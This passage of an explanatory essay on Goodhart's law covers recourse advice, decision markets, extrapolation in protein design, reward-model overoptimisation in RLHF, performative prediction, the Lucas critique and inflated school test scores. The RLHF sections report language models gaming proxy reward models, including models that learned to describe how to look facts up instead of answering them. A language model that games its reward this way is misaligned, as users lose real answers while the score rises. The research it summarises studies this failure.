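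*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects to labelling inputs as causal or non-causal, because people often cannot change a measured input directly. They change something unmeasured that affects it, and several such things may affect the same input. A test score, for instance, can rise because a pupil has learned the subject or because she has memorised last year's answers. This seems right, and it means that causal claims should be about actions. An employer needs to know what happens when people do the particular things that raise the score.

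### Advice that changes only the decision

Software can tell people rejected by a bank or an employer which changes would get them accepted. Computer scientists call this advice algorithmic recourse. The standard method finds the change that takes the least effort to reverse the model's prediction. A more sophisticated method accounts for how inputs affect each other, but it is still designed to change the prediction.

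König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that screens visitors with a model that predicts whether they have Covid. Coughing is a symptom, so the cheapest advice to a rejected visitor might be to take cough drops. The visitor gets in and is just as likely to be infected. The hospital could make the model ignore symptoms, but they are among its best inputs. König and colleagues would rather keep the model and change the advice. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

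P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the real outcome that everyone wants, x is what we know about the person, and γ is a chosen level of confidence. For the hospital, such an action might be vaccination.

If the model is still accurate for people who follow the advice, most of them will also be accepted. Suppose γ is 95% and the model accepts anyone whose predicted chance is above 50%. The average predicted chance for these people is then at least 95%. Accepted people have a predicted chance of at most 100% and rejected people at most 50%, so at least 90% of them must be accepted for the average to reach 95%.

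König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people because nobody can observe what would have happened to a real person under each alternative action. In the three datasets where changing a symptom could reverse the prediction, following the standard methods' recommendations almost never improved the real outcome. In a simulation of hiring programmers, the standard methods only recommended that applicants polish their profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, for example by uploading more changes. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Other models that the researchers had trained on the same data to similar accuracy also often rejected applicants who had followed the standard recommendations.

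The better advice takes applicants more effort to follow, and someone who only wants the job may prefer to spend an evening on GitHub. The advice also depends on knowing which inputs cause the outcome and on there being no hidden common causes. The researchers gave their method this knowledge, which a real employer would rarely have. The advice also doesn't help people the model has treated unfairly. If the hospital's model rejects a visitor because of her country of origin, she needs to know this so that she can contest the decision.

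König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, show that advice to change a symptom rather than a cause can stop working when many people follow it and the company retrains its model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design models that leave people less to gain from such changes.

### Forecasts conditional on a decision

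Suppose Tesla's board wants a forecast to help it decide whether to fire Elon Musk. It could open two betting markets on the company's share price six months from now. One refunds traders if the board doesn't fire Musk, and the other refunds them if he leaves. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets, a system he calls futarchy.

The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices estimate P(outcome | decision), while the board needs P(outcome | do(decision)). The two can differ widely. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and trials of vitamin D pills have found little or no effect on deaths. Similarly, traders may expect a low share price if Musk is fired because a fall in the price would lead the board to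 fire him. They may also suspect that a chair who fired him would be pursuing a grudge and would damage the company in other ways.

Letting the market make the decision does not always help. In an example from Dynomight, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and traders think there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

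Suppose there is an even chance that traders will learn the truth about coin B before the market closes. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A, and anyone who bought B gets a refund. The fair price p for B is therefore

p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41p)

which gives 74 cents. If the chance that B is heads were only 45%, its price would still be 62 cents, above the 60 cents for A. Whenever the market closed before the truth came out, the organiser would flip the worse coin.

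Bolton Bailey ran a real market on a simpler version, and traders did bid the price of B far above that of A until the organiser revealed the truth. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts these results but says they occur only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. He proposes deciding as soon as prices are set, and treating waiting as a separate option with its own market. He also wants decision makers to trade, so that prices include what they know.

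*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this is not enough. Its example is a proposal to build a huge bronze bull in Times Square, which would cost more than it was worth. Traders might think a city would approve the bull only in good times, and so expect more prosperity if it is built. The essay argues that this belief could sustain itself even if the market made the decision, because traders with private news about the economy would use the bull to bet on that news.

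The disagreement is about whether approval would reveal anything that traders did not already know when they set the final prices. Even on the essay's account, the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed about the economy. Evidence from practice is limited. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether customers would like new car features if the company tested them, and traders overrated the unpopular features. They may have assumed that Ford would test only good ideas, but the essay itself calls this evidence circumstantial.

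### Deciding at random

Making some decisions at random would break the link between the decision and what it reveals. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. He thinks this would do much less harm than randomly adopting bad ones.

The result depends heavily on which bets count. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and an index of prosperity is 100 in good times and 60 in bad. The bull lowers the index by 1 in either case. A mayor who knows the city's finances better than the traders do approves the bull in 90% of good times and 10% of bad times.

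| Rule | Forecast if approved | Forecast if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor always decides | 95 | 64 |
| Chance overturns 5% of approvals | 95 | 65.5 |
| The same, but bets on rejection count only if chance overturned an approval | 95 | 96 |

Under the first rule, the bull seems to add 31 points. The random rejections hardly change this estimate if traders' bets also count when the mayor rejects the bull for her own reasons. Only the last rule gives the true effect, a loss of 1 point. A commenter on Hanson's proposal made much the same argument.

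But traders have little reason to bet accurately when their bets rarely count. The essay on the bronze bull gives the example of a contractor that bids up the forecast for its own firm, in a system where only 1% of decisions are random and officials usually follow the prices. The contractor's bets would count only one time in 200, while the higher price would win it the contract nearly 80% of the time. Anyone who bet against the contractor would tie up money for the same small chance of a profit.

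Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, propose dividing each payout by the probability of the action that was taken. A bet that counts once in 200 times then pays 200 times as much. In the mayor's case, if she announced her probabilities and then drew lots, an approval in bad times would count nine times as much as one in good times, so good and bad times would have equal weight in the forecast, as they do in reality. Traders would then earn the most on average by forecasting honestly, at least if they don't mind risk and don't try to mislead each other for later gain. So the essay's conclusion that no payout rule can both reward causal forecasts and let people act on them seems too strong.

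This solution requires the decision maker to leave some chance of every action, including ones that look terrible. Chen and colleagues prove that no system without this feature can always make honesty the best strategy. As the unwanted actions become less likely, the most that the organiser might have to pay increases, with no limit as their probability approaches zero. If a board left a 1% chance of firing a good chief executive and the draw went against him, it would have to fire him and multiply the payouts by 100.

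## What happens when inputs are pushed beyond the data

Even when an input has a real effect on the outcome, pushing it too far may improve the outcome less than expected. People learn how the two are related from values that have already occurred, but an optimiser usually moves towards values that have not. This is the extremal mechanism in Garrabrant's taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In "model insufficiency", the fitted relationship is too simple to hold at the extremes. In a "change in regime", the fitted relationship may be exactly right for ordinary values, but a different one applies at the extremes.

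### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that wheat yield, in tonnes per hectare, depends on the amount of nitrogen fertiliser, N, in kilograms per hectare:

yield = 3 + 0.05N − 0.000125N²

The best amount is 200 kg, which gives 8 tonnes. But farmers in the district have never used more than 80 kg. An analyst collects results spread evenly between 0 and 80 kg, fits a straight line, and gets

estimated yield = 3.13 + 0.04N

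Within the observed range, the line is off by at most about 0.13 tonnes and accounts for 99.6% of the variation in yield. But a straight line has no peak, so a farmer who trusts it will use as much fertiliser as his spreader can apply, say 400 kg.

| Nitrogen (kg) | Estimated yield | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 80 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| 400 | 19.1 | 3.0 |

He harvests no more than he would have without fertiliser. A smaller increase would have helped, since any amount between 80 and 320 kg gives a better yield than 80 kg does.

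The true curve bends slightly within the old range too, so the analyst could in principle have found the problem there. But if yields also vary by about half a tonne between plots for other reasons, she would need roughly 270 plots to have a 50% chance of detecting the bend.

With a change of regime, no number of plots is enough. Heavy doses of nitrogen can make wheat grow so tall that it falls over, and results from lightly fertilised fields contain no sign of this. Manheim and Garrabrant write this case as

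G = M + x when M ≤ a

G = M + y when M > a

where M is the proxy and G is the real quantity. Data from below a reveal x but nothing about y. One of their examples is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

### Searching for the design with the highest score

Engineers who want a better protein or material often cannot afford to test many candidates. Instead they train a predictor on designs that somebody has already measured, then search for the design with the highest predicted score. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review the methods for doing this. In the standard one, engineers choose the predictor f that minimises the average squared error over the measured designs. They then start from a known design x and repeatedly change it in the direction in which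 the predicted score rises fastest:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f(xₜ)

Here η is the size of each step. This is the most literal way to improve a forecast by changing its inputs.

The search finds the predictor's errors because it follows the slope of the predicted score, f(x) = g(x) + e(x), where g is the design's real performance and e is the error. That slope is the slope of g plus the slope of e. Near the measured designs, training has kept e small, so most of the slope reflects real improvement. Further away, training doesn't limit e because there are no measurements, and real improvements become harder to find, so more and more of the slope comes from error. Nobody measures the new designs during the search, so nothing corrects it.

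Searching all possible designs makes the problem worse than choosing from a short list of noisy estimates, because there are so many designs. Even a small protein has more than 10⁷⁰ possible sequences, so a predictor that is wrong about only a tiny fraction of them can still be wrong about a huge number. Testing the predictor on more designs like those in the training data gives little protection. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and the best designs as the main source of error in the final result.

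Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, compared measurements of GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies, with predictions from models trained on variants with one or two mutations. They trained 100 networks on the same data, varying only the random starting values. The networks' predictions were similar for variants within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged increasingly beyond that, and some became too extreme to be plausible.

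The researchers then used several kinds of predictor to design proteins with 5 to 50 mutations, all with high predicted scores, and tested them in yeast. Nearly all of the simpler predictors' designs with 5 or 10 mutations bound antibodies better than the natural protein. Success fell sharply with more mutations, and all five of the 20-mutation designs that the researchers examined more closely bound less well than the natural protein. Some complex networks produced proteins that still seemed to fold with 50 mutations but no longer bound antibodies. The network that was best at identifying the strongest four-mutation variants in existing data was worse at design than the simpler ones, so accurate prediction did not guarantee good designs.

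*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) reports a more complete failure. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and reports how confident the prediction is. The researchers searched for sequences that maximised this confidence and chose 150 with high scores. When they tried to produce the proteins in bacteria, almost none were soluble, and the few that were all failed the tests for the intended structure.

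The team then kept the shapes, discarded the sequences, and wrote new ones with ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given shape. Of the 96 new proteins, 71 were produced at high levels, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. Crystal structures of seven closely matched the intended shapes. The search had found workable shapes but bad sequences for them. The researchers still checked the new sequences with AlphaFold2, but they used it to compare a few dozen candidates rather than to guide hundreds of steps. A second structure predictor gave low confidence scores to most of the original sequences but accepted almost all the new ones, so checking with it first might have avoided the failed experiment. AlphaDesign, a later method based on AlphaFold, still relies on redesigning the sequences.

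Even without a search, this kind of confidence can be a weak proxy for what a designer wants. *Energy-based generative models for monoclonal antibodies* compared AlphaFold 3's confidence with measured binding strength for 60 antibodies and found an absolute rank correlation of only 0.27. Forty of the 60 were the strongest and weakest binders in the data, which should have made a correlation easier to detect.

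### How far a language model can follow a reward model

The most careful measurements of this effect come from studies of reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of replies from a language model and train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer. They then train the language model to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

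*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people because human judgements are expensive. This model supplied the preference labels used to train smaller reward models, and its "gold" score counted as the truth. The researchers optimised replies for the smaller models' scores in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often.

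They measured the optimisation pressure by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of replies has moved from that of the starting model. Its unit is the nat. Restricting a model to replies that it would have given one time in 100 amounts to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so an n of 1,000 gives 5.9 nats and an n of 60,000 gives 10. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed

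best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β makes the gains fade sooner. At the peak of the first curve the slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The peak is therefore at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The whole gain has disappeared at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 4 nats, or an n of about 150, the gain would vanish at 16 nats, which takes an n of about 24 million.

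Few people would run best-of-n that far, but reinforcement learning can go that far. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The two methods' distances are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same improvement.

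Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it successfully to predict results up to 60,000. The exact shape of the other curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits results from training methods that have no separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fits them about equally well.

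Independent, normally distributed errors could not make the gold score fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which suggests they were more reliable on unusual replies.

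The experiment shows how small reward models diverge from a larger one, which is only a model of human preferences. Quality as judged by people might fall before the larger model's gold score does, because the small and large models may make the same mistakes.

### Why the true score turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviours, which form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. Eventually the agent reaches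 a face and has to move along it to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a saleswoman earns one bonus point for every sale. A sale to someone who needs the product is worth 1 to her firm, while a sale to someone who doesn't costs it ½ in returns and complaints. There are 100 customers who need the product and 300 who don't. If she sells to both groups at the same rate, she has 200 points when she runs out of customers who need the product, and the firm has gained 50. If she then sells to the remaining 200, her points rise to 400 and the firm ends up with a loss of 50.

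Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop:

stop when (gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < ‖R₁‖ sin θ

Here ‖R₁‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise, and θ is the largest angle that might separate it from the true reward. In the sales example, points rise at a rate of √2 (about 1.41) while both kinds of sale are growing, and at a rate of 1 afterwards. θ is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34 and the rule stops her at 100 sales of each kind. If her manager knew that the angle was at most 45 degrees, the threshold would be 1 and she could safely continue, because no true reward that close to the proxy would fall with an extra sale.

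The researchers simulated 30,400 cases in small artificial environments, and the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of them. This percentage is a poor guide to how often proxies fail in ordinary use, because the researchers generated theirs at random. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within an angle θ of the proxy would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. If θ is set too small, the rule may not prevent a fall.

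### How much pressure a reward model can bear

Gao and colleagues had found that more training data made reward models safer to optimise, but they found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true score. Once K passes the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of useful pressure. When p is 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit by 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a much larger gold model than Gao's,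 the best gains grew about as slowly as this predicts.

A reward model's average error can also give a misleading idea of how much harm it may do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in the worst case, any method of choosing replies falls short of the target by at least

¼√(C × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary replies and C measures how rare the desired replies are. If the target is to reply at random from the best 1% of answers, C is 100. A typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can then cost 0.25.

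Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that with such a penalty the gold score levelled off rather than collapsing, but 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score.

The stable average also hid serious losses. One of the reward models gave higher scores to replies that looked diligent, and language models trained on it learned to explain how to look up a fact instead of stating it. In the worst case, the share of simple factual questions left unanswered rose from 21% to 98%, and the share answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. The gold score was again a combination of reward models, which may have scored such replies too highly.

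### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to stay close to the starting model, but Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping sooner. Staying close also depends on the reward model being reliable near that starting model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) tests this assumption in a toy model small enough to calculate exactly. When the reward model scored rare, poor replies too highly, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 under moderate optimisation pressure, then fell to 0.40 as the pressure increased. When it scored an already common reply too highly, the true reward fell from the start.

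Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar options. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains predictors not to overestimate designs just outside the data, which makes a search less likely to select them. In the GB1 experiment, Fahlberg and colleagues combined their 100 networks using either the median prediction or a pessimistic one near the bottom of the range. Both methods worked about as well as the simpler predictors and better than single networks of the same type. Combining networks may therefore have mattered more than pessimism, although the pessimistic version produced the most distant design that still worked, a weak binder with 20 mutations.

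Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism to best-of-n sampling. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical replies. When the prediction was poor, they treated the reply as unfamiliar and lowered its score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), first at the best n and then at n = 512.

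| Basis for choosing | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with pessimism | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The method adds about as much computation as the reward model's scoring already uses. On the reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar reply worked best, so some of the benefit probably comes from typical answers being right more often. A developer who stopped at the right n could have reached 79.3% on the mathematics problems without any pessimism, but finding that n requires problems with known answers.

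A method can also be too cautious. Huang and colleagues designed a pessimistic method that provably does not get worse as n grows. Yu and colleagues, who include one of its designers, consider it too conservative in practice because it also rejects unusual replies that really are better.

Fresh data can extend the range in which the reward model is reliable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's replies may not be enough, because training moves the language model away from them. Developers can collect comparisons of the new replies and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final score, so going from one round to three would add as much as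 going from three to nine. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. With human judges, each round would also require new comparisons.

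## How people's reactions change what a measure means

People respond to how others measure them, whereas wheat does not respond to a farmer's estimate of its yield. When a bank rewards old accounts, some applicants acquire old accounts, and the bank can no longer infer what it used to from an account's age. Garrabrant's adversarial mechanism covers people who do this on purpose to make a proxy look good. But a measure can also lose its old meaning when people honestly adapt to a new policy, as a famous argument in economics describes.

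### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s economists used large statistical models both to forecast the economy and to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that success at forecasting was no evidence that the models could compare policies. The models' equations describe what households and firms chose to do, given what they expected. Expectations depend partly on government policy, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the equations describe.

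One of his examples was a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by treating it as a permanent price cut. If a machine costs £100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and borrowing costs 14%, owning it for a year costs £29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to £90 both now and next year, so a year's ownership costs £26.10.

A firm that expects the credit to end after a year pays £90 plus £12.60 in interest, but it expects new machines to cost £100 again next year and its used one to be worth £85. Owning the machine for the year therefore costs £17.60. The saving is £11.40 instead of £2.90, so the firm's incentive to invest now is almost four times as strong. Firms that have learned to expect occasional credits will also put off buying when there is none. Lucas calculated that introducing a credit that is typically absent for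 five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method implied, or somewhat less if firms take time to adjust.

He also discussed the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, a producer who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. Total output is then

output = normal output + sβ × (price level − expected price level), where s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

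Here β is how strongly producers respond to a rise in their own relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level. The term s is the share of a surprising price rise that producers interpret as higher demand for their own goods. Its formula has the same form as the shrinkage factor for noisy estimates.

If inflation averages 3%, output will be high in years when inflation is 5%, and an economist will find a stable relationship between inflation and output. But if the government raises inflation to 5% every year, people will come to expect it and output will return to normal. Erratic policy also weakens the relationship. If σ² starts equal to τ² and then triples, s falls from a half to a quarter, so an inflation surprise of the same size has half the effect.

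Nobody in these examples is trying to mislead anyone. The forecasters could keep their good record because they regularly adjusted their equations, for instance by lowering the constant after several forecasts in a row had been too high. Such adjustments improve forecasts for the next few months, but not forecasts of what an untried policy would do.

In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart says his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is rather more general, because it also covers the authorities' behaviour. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. A minister who has promised shorter hospital waits, for example, has little reason to look closely at how hospitals record them. Lucas's argument is broader in another respect, since it applies to any change of policy, even if no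 measure becomes a target.

Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that Lucas also offered forecasters a way around this problem. They can model how people form expectations and make choices, then work out how the same people would behave under the new policy. Lucas thought this could work for rules that a government announces and people understand, but not for one-off decisions. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence".

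Marcellino and Salmon (2001), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, object that Lucas treats the public as rational but gives the government no reason for changing its policy. They argue that the critique loses much of its force if the government and the public anticipate each other. This is plausible for a central bank that reacts to inflation in a familiar way, because people's past behaviour already allows for its reactions, but less plausible for a reform as new as Britain's in 1971.

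### Forecasts that change what they predict

Like a policy, a forecast can change outcomes if people act on it. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses the model θ that makes the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. If the forecasts are performative, the data depend on the model in use. With D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on model θ, the developer can aim for either of two things:

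- An optimal model has the smallest average error on the data that it produces: it minimises the error of θ on D(θ).
- A stable model θₛ fits the data that it produces better than any other model would: it minimises the error of θ on D(θₛ). Retraining on those data returns the same model.

In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a school has two equal-sized groups of pupils. Without any forecasts, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would pass an exam. But teachers see the forecasts and give more attention to pupils who seem likely to pass. A group's pass rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 3 points its forecast is above 50%, and falls by 1 point for every 3 points its forecast is below 50%.

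| Model | Forecast pass rates | Actual pass rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 60% and 40% | 63.3% and 36.7% | 0.233 |
| Stable | 65% and 35% | 65% and 35% | 0.228 |
| Optimal | 80% and 20% | 70% and 30% | 0.220 |

If the school keeps retraining, its forecast for the first group rises from 60% to 63.3%, then 64.4%, and eventually settles at 65%. The stable model forecasts both groups correctly. The optimal model has a lower average error despite being 10 points out for each group, because it pushes the groups towards more predictable results. "Optimal" refers only to forecast accuracy, and a head teacher would be unlikely to want this model because it lowers the second group's pass rate from 40% to 30%.

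If the first group's pass rate would naturally be μ points above 50%, and each point of forecast above 50% adds ε points to that rate, then the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) points above 50% and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) points above 50%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The most that the data can move per unit change in the model is ε. The loss is the penalty for errors. Its minimum curvature as the model changes is γ, and the fastest rate at which its slope can change with the model or the data is β. If two schools start with different models, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

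If people react too sharply to a forecast, retraining may never settle. For example, drivers might all avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of 100% then empties the road, so the retrained app forecasts 0%, which causes a jam, and the cycle repeats forever.

Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data, so weak reactions do little harm. With stronger reactions, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In one of its examples, retraining converges to the worst model available.

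### Weights that allow for manipulation

Performative prediction assumes that people's reactions change smoothly with the model, but *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it doesn't derive those reactions from what people want. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) do so in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. In their model, a statistician fits a formula to honest records and publishes it. The people who will be scored with it then alter their own figures, at a cost, to get a better forecast.

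In the simplest case, a lender scores firms on one figure, x, and the honest records give a forecast of b₀ + bx. A firm can add a to its figure at a cost of ½ca². It chooses a to maximise

b(x + a) − ½ca²

The best choice is a = b/c, which raises the forecast by b²/c. This increase is the same for every firm, so the lender can keep the weight b and subtract b²/c from the constant b₀.

But a small firm may find it harder than a large one to add £1 million to its reported sales. If the cost depends on the percentage change, say ½ca²/x, the best choice is a = (b/c)x. Large firms then add more than small ones, and changing the constant cannot correct for that. The lender needs a new weight, w, that gives the right forecast from the inflated figure:

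w(1 + w/c) = b, so w = (√(c² + 4bc) − c) / 2

With b = 3 and c = 4, the ordinary regression weight of 3 would lead firms to inflate their figures by 75%. With the corrected weight of 2, firms inflate by 50%, so each unit of a firm's true figure earns 2 × 1.5 = 3 points, as the lender wanted.

This correction is not always possible. If the lender deducts points for debt, a heavier weight also makes firms hide more of it. With c = 4, the lender cannot deduct more than 1 point per unit of true debt, whatever weight it chooses.

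Statisticians often keep weights small to stop a formula from fitting noise. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared weights, Σb², and lasso limits the sum of their absolute values, Σ|b|. Hennessy and Goodhart show that both methods also limit the error from manipulation. With several inputs and the first kind of cost, the forecast is too high by Σb²/c, so if ridge regression caps Σb² at t, the error can't exceed t/c.

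For lasso, let the cost of changing an input by a be |a|ᵏ/k. The error is then the sum over the weights of |b| raised to the power k/(k − 1), which approaches Σ|b| as k grows. In that limit, the cost approaches zero for changes of up to one unit and grows without bound for larger ones. Everyone therefore changes every input by one unit, and the error equals Σ|b|, the sum that lasso caps.

The corrected formulas remove the error that these penalties only reduce, but they don't stop the manipulation. A firm that reported honestly would look worse than it is, so every firm pays to inflate its figures and none gains. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores that cost, so chooses a weaker penalty than is best for society. Averaging different models reduces the waste. If two models each put a weight of 2 on a different input, their average puts 1 on each, and Σb² falls from 4 to 2,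 which halves what firms spend on manipulation.

Hennessy and Goodhart suggest a general procedure: for each candidate formula, work out how people would respond, alter the old records to match, and keep the formula that predicts best. This applies Lucas's solution to a score. It requires knowing what manipulation costs and assumes that everyone faces the same costs, which seems the weakest part in practice. If some firms can manipulate more cheaply, a high score will partly reflect a firm's ability to manipulate it.

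### Rewarded tests and unrewarded ones

Schools provide good evidence about such reactions because pupils sometimes take two tests of the same subject, only one of which has consequences. In Texas in the 1990s, pupils had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. The scores also affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and, in some cases, paid. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the TAAS with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has no consequences for pupils or schools.

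Between 1994 and 1998, the NAEP reading scores of fourth graders in Texas rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Their TAAS reading scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the group. A gain of 0.15 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the earlier scores to the 56th, while a gain of 0.49 moves her to the 69th.

The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black pupils. The gap widened slightly on NAEP but shrank a great deal on the TAAS, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP.

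Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade NAEP mathematics scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, far more than in the country as a whole. The TAAS gains were even larger, although they covered a slightly different period.

Klein and colleagues could not establish why the test results diverged, but they thought narrow preparation plausibly explained it. Texas published the TAAS questions each year, and the next year's questions were very similar. The tests may also have covered different skills. Pupils may have tried less hard on NAEP, but if this was the same every year, it would not affect the gains.

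In a smaller study by the same team, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texan schools took three other tests a few weeks after the TAAS. Individual pupils' TAAS mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test. For the schools' average scores, the correlation was only 0.02, although the averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. We would expect this if some schools prepared their pupils for the TAAS much more than others did, since the scores would still distinguish pupils within a school. But 20 schools from one part of the state are too few to establish that this happened.

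Chicago used a different incentive. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades who missed a minimum score in reading or mathematics had to attend a six-week summer school. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores on the high-stakes test rose mainly because of test-specific skills and greater effort, with no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made some repeat a year before the rules required it, and shifted effort away from science and social studies. Campbell had predicted this kind of harm to the activity being measured.

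*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests, so Texas and Chicago were not unusual. But scores can be inflated even when students are really learning more. Education Week (2010) reported on a study that found scores had risen on both state tests and NAEP in nearly all cases, though the states that gained most on their own tests were often not the ones that gained most on NAEP.

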